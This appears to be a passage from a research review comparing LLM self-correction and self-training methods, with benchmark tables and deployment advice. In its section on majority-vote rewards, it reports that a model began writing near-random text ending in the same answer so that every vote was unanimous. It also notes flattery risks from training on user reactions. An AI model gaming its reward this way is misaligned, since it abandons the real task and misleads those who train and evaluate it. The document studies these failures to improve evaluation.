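
| Measure (%) | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia, gap | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku, gap | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

On trivia, even the largest model gained almost nothing from checking its answers, because checking who wrote a novel takes the same knowledge as naming the author. On sudoku, only the largest models benefited, even though anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid. About 26% of the answers that the 72B model accepted were right, roughly three times the rate for its answers overall. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models hadn't learned to check sudoku because their pretraining data contained few checked puzzles, though plenty of checked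 mathematics.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Combining different checks can widen the gap a little. For Qwen2-72B, none of the three checks alone gave a gap above 2.5 points, but accepting only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

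### A guarantee from consistency

Contradictions between a model's answers can also reveal faults without the model having to judge the answers. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) calls a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to inputs that mean the same thing, such as two wordings of a question. Its method replaces the original model with the closest coherent one.

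They prove that this brings the model closer, on average, to an ideal model that is itself coherent. If $D$ is a suitable measure of distance, the result takes the form

$$D(\pi_{\text{ideal}}, \pi_{\text{coherent}}) \le D(\pi_{\text{ideal}}, \pi_{\text{start}}) - D(\pi_{\text{coherent}}, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The improvement is at least as large as the change to the model. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and the model gives yes a probability of 90% for one wording and 50% for another. The coherent model closest to it in squared distance gives yes a probability of 70% for both. The total squared error falls from $0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$ to $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. This drop of 0.08 equals the squared distance that the model moved.

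However, a smaller error does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the model assigns it a probability of 60% under one wording and 20% under the other. The coherent model assigns it 40% under both. The total squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but greedy decoding used to answer one wording correctly and now answers both incorrectly. As with the vote, consistency strengthens whichever answer has more support overall, even if that answer is wrong.

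The guarantee also assumes that the different wordings are equivalent and that averaging two permitted models always gives another permitted model. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally meet the second condition. Mohri and colleagues extend the result to finite samples, approximate coherence and an ideal model that is not perfectly coherent. They also prove that any method with a similar guarantee must have a similar structure. Their theory describes when consistency should help, but they do not measure how much a language model would gain.

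### Loss of variety

Sharpening concentrates probability on fewer answers, so it necessarily reduces variety to some extent. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) tested what else is lost when a model trains on its own answers for several rounds. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and datasets covering common sense, mathematics and programming. After initial fine-tuning on reference answers, each model wrote 50 answers per problem. The researchers used an answer key to separate right answers from wrong ones, then trained the next round with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or the two in turn.

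Accuracy rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B gained 11 points when the researchers alternated the two kinds of training. At the same time, its answers, both right and wrong, became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Bad labels cannot explain the loss, because the answer key kept wrong answers from counting as right ones.

Performance on unfamiliar problems depended on the training method. Wu, Li and Liu trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which have five difficulty levels. Supervised fine-tuning, alone or alternating with DPO, made the model worse at these problems. DPO alone raised its overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, so the average alone would wrongly suggest a general improvement in algebra.

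Wu and colleagues then examined the problems that later versions of Mistral solved and the first version had failed. Given up to 64 tries at each problem, the first version solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the later rounds mainly taught the model to select right answers it could already produce. This is strong evidence for mathematics and code, where lucky guesses are rare. It is much weaker for the common-sense questions, which have five options, so ten random guesses would include the right one 89% of the time.

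### Collapse under majority-vote rewards

Without correct answers to check against, the loop can fail completely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes as the reward, much as TTRL does, but on large sets of practice problems.

At first this worked almost as well as training with an answer key. On three competition tests not in the training data, accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, the model reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with the key. But after 400 to 600 training steps, accuracy began to fall sharply, while training with the key continued to bring gradual gains.

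The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximizes the reward: if every solution ends in 1, every vote is unanimous and every solution is rewarded. The collapse goes further than in the two-answer example, where the model only settles on a popular wrong answer to some questions, because here it stopped solving the problems at all.

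Training on a small test set did not cause the same drop. The model soon settled on one answer to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Once every vote was unanimous, all solutions to a problem received the same reward, so further training had little effect. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large dataset is riskier because its constant supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards agreement.

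They tested three remedies on DAPO:

- Stop at the peak. A labelled sample of just 1% of the problems was enough to find it, and accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same step.
- Take the votes from the original model once and keep those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, so updating the votes had brought little benefit.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse over three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training with the key on the whole set. The size of the majority was a good enough measure of difficulty, so this selection needed no labels.

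The first remedy restores a little outside information. The other two still rely on what the model already knew, but they make it harder to earn a reward by agreeing on nonsense.

### Gains from random rewards

Even a reward that carries no information can raise a model's score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured the gain in accuracy on MATH-500.

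| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer that matched the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| An answer that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

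One possible source of the improvement is a habit of writing solutions as Python code, without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to write code also raised its score.

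Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from uninformative rewards, and some got worse. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on a range of models, it consistently improved the Qwen models but often failed to improve the others. TTRL's large gains on Qwen are therefore weak evidence that it works in general, although Zuo and colleagues reported improvements for Llama 3.1 8B.

The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page from the same project, an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

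Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. Random rewards should raise and lower probabilities equally, but the limit cuts off some of these changes, leaving a bias towards whatever the model already prefers.

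Others suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards brought stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. On AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen. This addresses only part of the concern, because the reported memorisation involves test problems.

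Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a more carefully chosen, task-focused mixture. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

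| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from identical data, so answer quality cannot explain the difference. The instruction in the input also mattered. When the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

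Random rewards produced very large gains in the best runs, but they are not a practical training method. Average gains were far smaller, and a developer would need an answer key to know which of the 16 runs had succeeded. Random rewards are useful instead as a control. If they produce most of the gain that another method does, that method has mainly brought out skills that the base model already had.

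A base model's score is also a poor guide to how much it can improve. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo2 that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

### Can training find new answers?

The sharpening account implies that a loop can only make existing answers more likely. The opposing view is that an outside check, such as an answer key or a set of tests, lets a model learn to solve problems it could not reliably solve before. The usual way to test this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

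$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose that training raises $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 50%. The user sees a large improvement on the first attempt. But with 1,000 attempts, both versions are almost certain to succeed at least once, so their pass@k is nearly the same. If the trained model does worse than the original at large $k$, it has lost some right answers that the original could produce.

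Song and colleagues found this pattern in their loop, which had no answer key. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. They suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Wu, Li and Liu's 2025 results show that a loop with an answer key can still merely select existing answers.

But an outside check does add information, because it identifies which answers are right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% and one wrong answer has 30%. A vote over 64 samples will almost always pick a wrong answer. An answer key can pick out the right one whenever it appears, which happens in 47% of such sets. Training on these rare successes makes the right answer more likely, and the skills involved may help the model solve harder problems. The right answer still has to appear in some samples, but it doesn't have to be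 the most common one.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Reasoning Cache*, where training with an answer key helped a model solve problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts. The original model also solved some of them when it could continue from summaries, so training accounts for only part of the success. The 256 failures also don't prove that a problem was beyond the original model's ability, because a model with a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 nearly half the time.

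Other results are harder to interpret. The OLMo2 version that rose from 3.5% to 55% with correct rewards may have learned something new, but Mao and colleagues measured only single attempts. The same applies to the steady gains from the answer key on DAPO. A higher pass@k also doesn't prove that an outside check caused the improvement. Apple's self-distillation method, for example, raised pass@5 on hard programming problems without checking any programs. With only five attempts, that gain could still come from making existing solutions more likely.

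Sharpening best describes loops that rely on votes or the model's own scores. It also fits short training runs with an answer key on problems the model can already solve within a few dozen attempts. The case for new abilities is strongest when a reliable check rewards rare successes over long training. If the model never produces a correct answer, it has no success to learn from, whether it judges its own answers or has them checked against a key. It then needs easier problems to build on, or outside help such as hints or solutions from a stronger model.

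## Which method suits which task, data and budget?

Published gains are a poor guide to choosing a method, because some come from the experiment's design rather than the method.

### Telling a real gain from an apparent one

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on self-correction up to May 2024 and found that many experiments had favoured correction unfairly. Like the early experiments on reasoning, some relied on the answer key, which real users don't have. RCI, a method that asks a model to find and fix problems in its answer, revised only wrong answers, and one Reflexion experiment told the model whether its answer matched the key.

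Other experiments started from needlessly bad drafts. In Self-Refine's dialogue task, the model was told to write a first response that was "not interesting" and "not very engaging", then to score responses on how interesting and engaging they were. Some of the refined responses' large lead must therefore come from undoing the first instruction. Kamoi and colleagues make a similar objection to Constitutional AI, where the model was not told to make its first reply harmless. The objection matters less there because the aim was to produce training data, not to show that revision beats a better prompt.

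If a model can look up outside information when it revises, such as by searching the web, a fair test also lets it do so before it writes the first draft. Feedback from running code is an exception, because there is nothing to run until a program exists.

Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model's own prompted criticism improved its answers on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

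A fair test must also give every method the same amount of computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods such as Self-Refine, Reflexion and debate with a majority vote that generated the same number of tokens. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 150 questions from each of two mathematics datasets. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With the 7B model on MATH-500, Self-Refine scored 66.7% and the vote 73.0%. Self-Refine's three rounds of criticism used almost five times as many tokens as a single answer, which also scored 66.7%.

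Another experiment compared letting a model pick the best of its own eight solutions with taking a vote on the same eight. On MATH-500, the 3B model scored 52.0% when it picked and 69.3% with the vote. For the 7B model, the two methods differed by 1.3 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

These results cover only small models and mathematics, and some other evidence favors revision. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a system that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On most tests it was at least as accurate as a vote over 20 samples, while using 2 to 12 times fewer tokens. Revision may therefore be worth the computation when a system has a good signal for when to stop.

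Developers should also log how often a method does anything. The smallest model in Mirzaei's tests marked all its answers correct, so Reflexion never retried and worked the same as a single attempt.

### Checking the judge

Most experiments on free text rely on a model judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, the longer answer was about 2.8 times the length of the other but added no facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A length correction that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

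The preference for formatting was stronger. Four of the five judges favoured text with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Removing the formatting from both answers before judging is an easy precaution.

Cutting answers to a fixed length, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, can hide a real advantage. When Soumik paired complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, the judges rightly chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Reporting answer length next to the win rate and using a length-controlled win rate is safer.

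Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik found almost no order bias between identical answers. Where one answer was clearly better, the remedy lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts from 73.4% to 62.3%, because ties replaced correct ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding was a better default, and raised Claude's agreement on the same pairs from 74.0% to 87.0%.

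None of the controls that Soumik tested removed length bias from every judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images also favour wordy answers, as well as answers they generated themselves. Evaluating free text therefore still requires a small human comparison. In the PIT experiments, people clearly preferred PIT to Self-Refine where two automatic judges rated the two methods almost equal.

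### Correction methods side by side

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 correction methods with a plain prompt and with step-by-step reasoning, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over several models, followed by token use and accuracy from a separate test on 150 MATH problems.

| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | Tokens, cost test | Accuracy, cost test |
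|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 791 | 68.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 1,804 | 69.5 |
| RCI | 20.0 | 87.0 | 74.9 | 1,780 | 70.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 2,019 | 75.0 |
| Self-Refine | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 | – | – |
| Reflexion without tools | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 1,460 | 72.8 |
| Reflexion with tools | 26.9 | 89.9 | 81.4 | 1,712 | 74.5 |
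| RARR | 36.8 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 533 | 76.3 |

In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. RARR searches the web for evidence and edits the draft to match it. Both seem to work much better here than the equal-budget experiments would suggest.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The plain prompt scored below 25% on GPQA, which is what random guessing would score on its four-option questions. Much of the gain there may come from repairing badly formatted answers. In a published example of Reflexion, the software gave the model the message "Answer is CORRECT", which is the kind of leak that Kamoi and colleagues warn about. In an example of RARR, the revised answer is only a placeholder. Reflexion without tools scored 10 points below the plain prompt on MATH in the main test, but 4 points above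 it in the cost test. The benchmark also doesn't compare the methods with majority voting at equal cost.

Tie and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as competitive, but it beat the plain prompt on only two of the seven datasets. Their results for fine-tuned correction are even harder to use, because they compare different kinds of models with one shared baseline. For example, a specialised mathematics model scored 70.2% on MATH against a baseline of 41.7%, but we can't tell how much of that difference came from the correction training and how much from the model's existing skill.

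The most useful figures are the rates at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed and spoiled answers on three difficult datasets. Chain-of-Verification fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if the first answers are right less than

$$\frac{0.408}{0.408 + 0.075} \approx 84\%$$

of the time. For RARR, which fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, the limit is about 91%. Claude answered 95.8% of the GSM8K questions correctly with the plain prompt, so neither method would help there unless it spoiled far fewer answers on easy questions. A developer can make the same calculation from a few hundred labelled cases before deciding whether to revise at all.

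### Combining several answers

*ODSA* (2026) argues for combining revision with sampling, because revising one answer gives the model no alternatives to draw on, and sampling many often produces a correct answer that the selection step misses. The simplest way to combine them is to sample several answers, put them all in one prompt and ask the model for a new answer.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, using three samples and one combining step. They allowed every method except the single answer four model calls. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, with length-controlled win rates in the AlpacaEval column.

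| Method | MATH | GPQA | AlpacaEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 76.5 | 41.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 |
| Self-Refine | 76.4 | 40.0 | 51.6 | 70.6 |
| Majority vote | 77.3 | 40.4 | – | – |
| Model picks the best | 76.8 | 38.4 | 50.2 | 72.6 |
| Combining answers | 78.3 | 42.2 | 55.9 | 74.2 |

Combining samples has a small advantage over a vote, and on GSM8K the two were almost equal. Combining is most useful for free text, where a vote is impossible. It works less well when the model handles long prompts poorly. On MATH, Llama 3 8B did best with five samples and slightly worse with more.

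In one example, two of three solutions to a problem about wolves and cougars were wrong, but the combined solution was right. Such cases do not prove that the model used the best parts of its drafts, because, as *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out, it may have picked the correct draft or solved the problem afresh. One can find out by comparing the result with another attempt made without the drafts.

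In *Learning to Refine* (2025), the gain from combining answers rather than voting on the same number of them tended to be larger for models with at least 14 billion weights. The process can also repeat, with each round combining answers from the last. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at combining answers this way. Repetition is also risky because a bad answer that survives one round influences all later rounds (*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, 2026).

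### The methods compared

The table counts the cost of an answer in generations, meaning separate pieces of text that a model writes.

| Method | Labels or preference data | Access to weights | Cost before use | Generations per answer | Tasks with good evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising and rewriting | None | No | Writing prompts | 7 for three rounds | Answers the model can check piece by piece | Misses errors, spoils right answers |
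| Rewriting after an outside check | Tests or a reliable tool | No | Building the check | 1 per attempt | Code, database queries | Satisfies weak tests, reuses a bad draft |
| Majority vote | None | No | None | 1 per sample | Mathematics, multiple choice | Selects a common mistake |
| Combining answers | None | No | Writing prompts | 1 per sample, plus 1 | Mathematics, science questions | Too many drafts for a small model |
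| Fine-tuning on selected answers | Questions, with a vote, key or tests | Yes | Sampling and training | 1 | Mathematics, code | Reinforces common mistakes, reduces variety |
| Training to self-correct | Answer key or tests | Yes | Reinforcement learning | 2 or more | Mathematics, code | Repeats the first answer |
| Reviser trained on preferences | Preference pairs | Only the reviser's | Training the reviser | 2 | Chat, summaries | Learns bad habits from the pairs, such as padding |
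| Preference training with the model as judge | Some human or model rankings to start | Yes | Sampling, judging and training | 1 | Chat, mostly according to model judges | Inflated scores, longer answers |
| Training on user reactions | Conversation logs | Yes | Filtering and training | 1 | Chat, adapting to one user | Flattery, one user's taste as everyone's default |

### When training pays for itself

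Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven generations per answer: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites. For fine-tuning, sampling 32 solutions to each of 10,000 practice questions takes 320,000 generations, and afterwards the model needs only one per answer. If the alternative takes $k$ generations per answer, training has repaid the sampling after

$$N = \frac{320{,}000}{k - 1}$$

queries. That is about 53,000 against the seven-generation loop and about 10,300 against a 32-sample vote. Few developers need a vote that large, though, and against eight samples the figure is about 46,000.

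The calculation leaves out the training run and assumes that the trained model's single answer is as good as the result of the loop or the vote. It also treats all generations as equally long. In Mirzaei's MATH-500 test of the 7B model, Self-Refine's seven generations used only as many tokens as 4.9 ordinary answers, which raises the figure from 53,000 to about 82,000. Counting input tokens would lower it, because the loop feeds drafts and critiques back into the model.

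Time matters as well as volume. A service with 300 queries a day takes about six months to reach 53,000, while one with 5,000 a day takes 11 days. After six months, the developer may want to switch to a newer model and would have to repeat the training.

The loop is also slow for the user, because each step must finish before the next can start, whereas the samples for a vote can run at the same time.

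### Code with tests, through an API

A developer who uses a commercial model through an API and has a set of tests should first try sending test failures back to the model so it can revise its program. Each message should include the input, the expected result and what the program did. The developer can compare this with generating new programs from scratch until one passes, using the same number of tokens. If that solves as many tasks, revision is unnecessary.

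The main measure should be the share of final programs that pass hidden tests, which never appear in a prompt. If further rounds raise the pass rate on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, they are only fitting the programs to weak tests. The developer should then write better tests before changing the method.

For a single request, the loop can stop when the program passes every visible test and one further check finds no fault. After three failed revisions, it is better to start again in a new conversation, since models tend to reuse the structure of a wrong draft. Throughout, the software should keep the version that passes the most tests.

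### A support assistant with chat logs

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model as a support assistant, and its customers have agreed to let their conversations be used for training. The first step is to read a sample of the complaints and address the recurring problems in the assistant's instructions. This costs almost nothing, and it keeps the company from later crediting training with a gain that a better prompt would have produced.

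If complaints remain, the company can have the model rewrite the bad answers using the customers' replies, filter the rewrites and train on the resulting pairs. It should also train a second version on rewrites made without the replies, because such rewrites produced most of the gain on standard benchmarks in the RLHI experiments. Rewriting 10,000 answers twice takes 20,000 generations, far fewer than the 320,000 in the earlier example, so training and human checking are likely to cost more than sampling.

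Customer satisfaction is a poor main measure, since customers may not know that the assistant has failed. The company's records show whether the refund went out and whether the customer contacted support again about the same problem. People can judge tone and clarity in a blind comparison, and a separate set of prompts should test for flattery. With 150 questions per comparison, Mirzaei could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so a two-point gain on a test of that size would not justify releasing a new model.

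Training should stop when the share of resolved problems stops rising on recent conversations the model has not seen. If flattery increases or one group of customers gets worse answers, the company should return to the previous version, even if average ratings have improved.

### Medical summaries with few experts

A hospital that wants summaries of patient records may have only two or three doctors with time to help. That rules out training a model to write medical critiques from human examples, since Kamoi and colleagues found that many such systems needed more than 100,000 training examples. Preference pairs would also take a lot of the doctors' time. Tie and colleagues recommend combining automatic correction with limited expert feedback in medicine, but did not test it.

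The doctors' time is better spent writing a checklist. They can review about 30 summaries, note what a good one must include and add these points to the first prompt. The first method to try is then to have the model check the summary against the record. It splits the summary into separate statements, looks for the passage that supports each one, and corrects or removes those without support. As with the list of politicians, each statement is easier to check than the whole summary. This check cannot reveal omissions, so the model should also list the medicines, allergies and test results in the record and look for each in the summary.

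The doctors should count unsupported statements and serious omissions in the summaries before and after revision, without knowing which version they are reading. Two doctors should score some of the same summaries to show how far they agree. A model judge's overall preference is not a suitable measure here, because the judge may favor a longer or better-formatted summary that contains a wrong dose.

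One revision is enough unless the check still finds a specific fault. If the doctors find that revision introduces as many serious errors as it removes, the hospital should drop it and keep the better first prompt. Even if a test finds no serious errors, a doctor should keep checking each summary before anyone relies on it, because a system that makes a serious error in 3% of summaries has about a 5% chance of producing 100 in a row without one.
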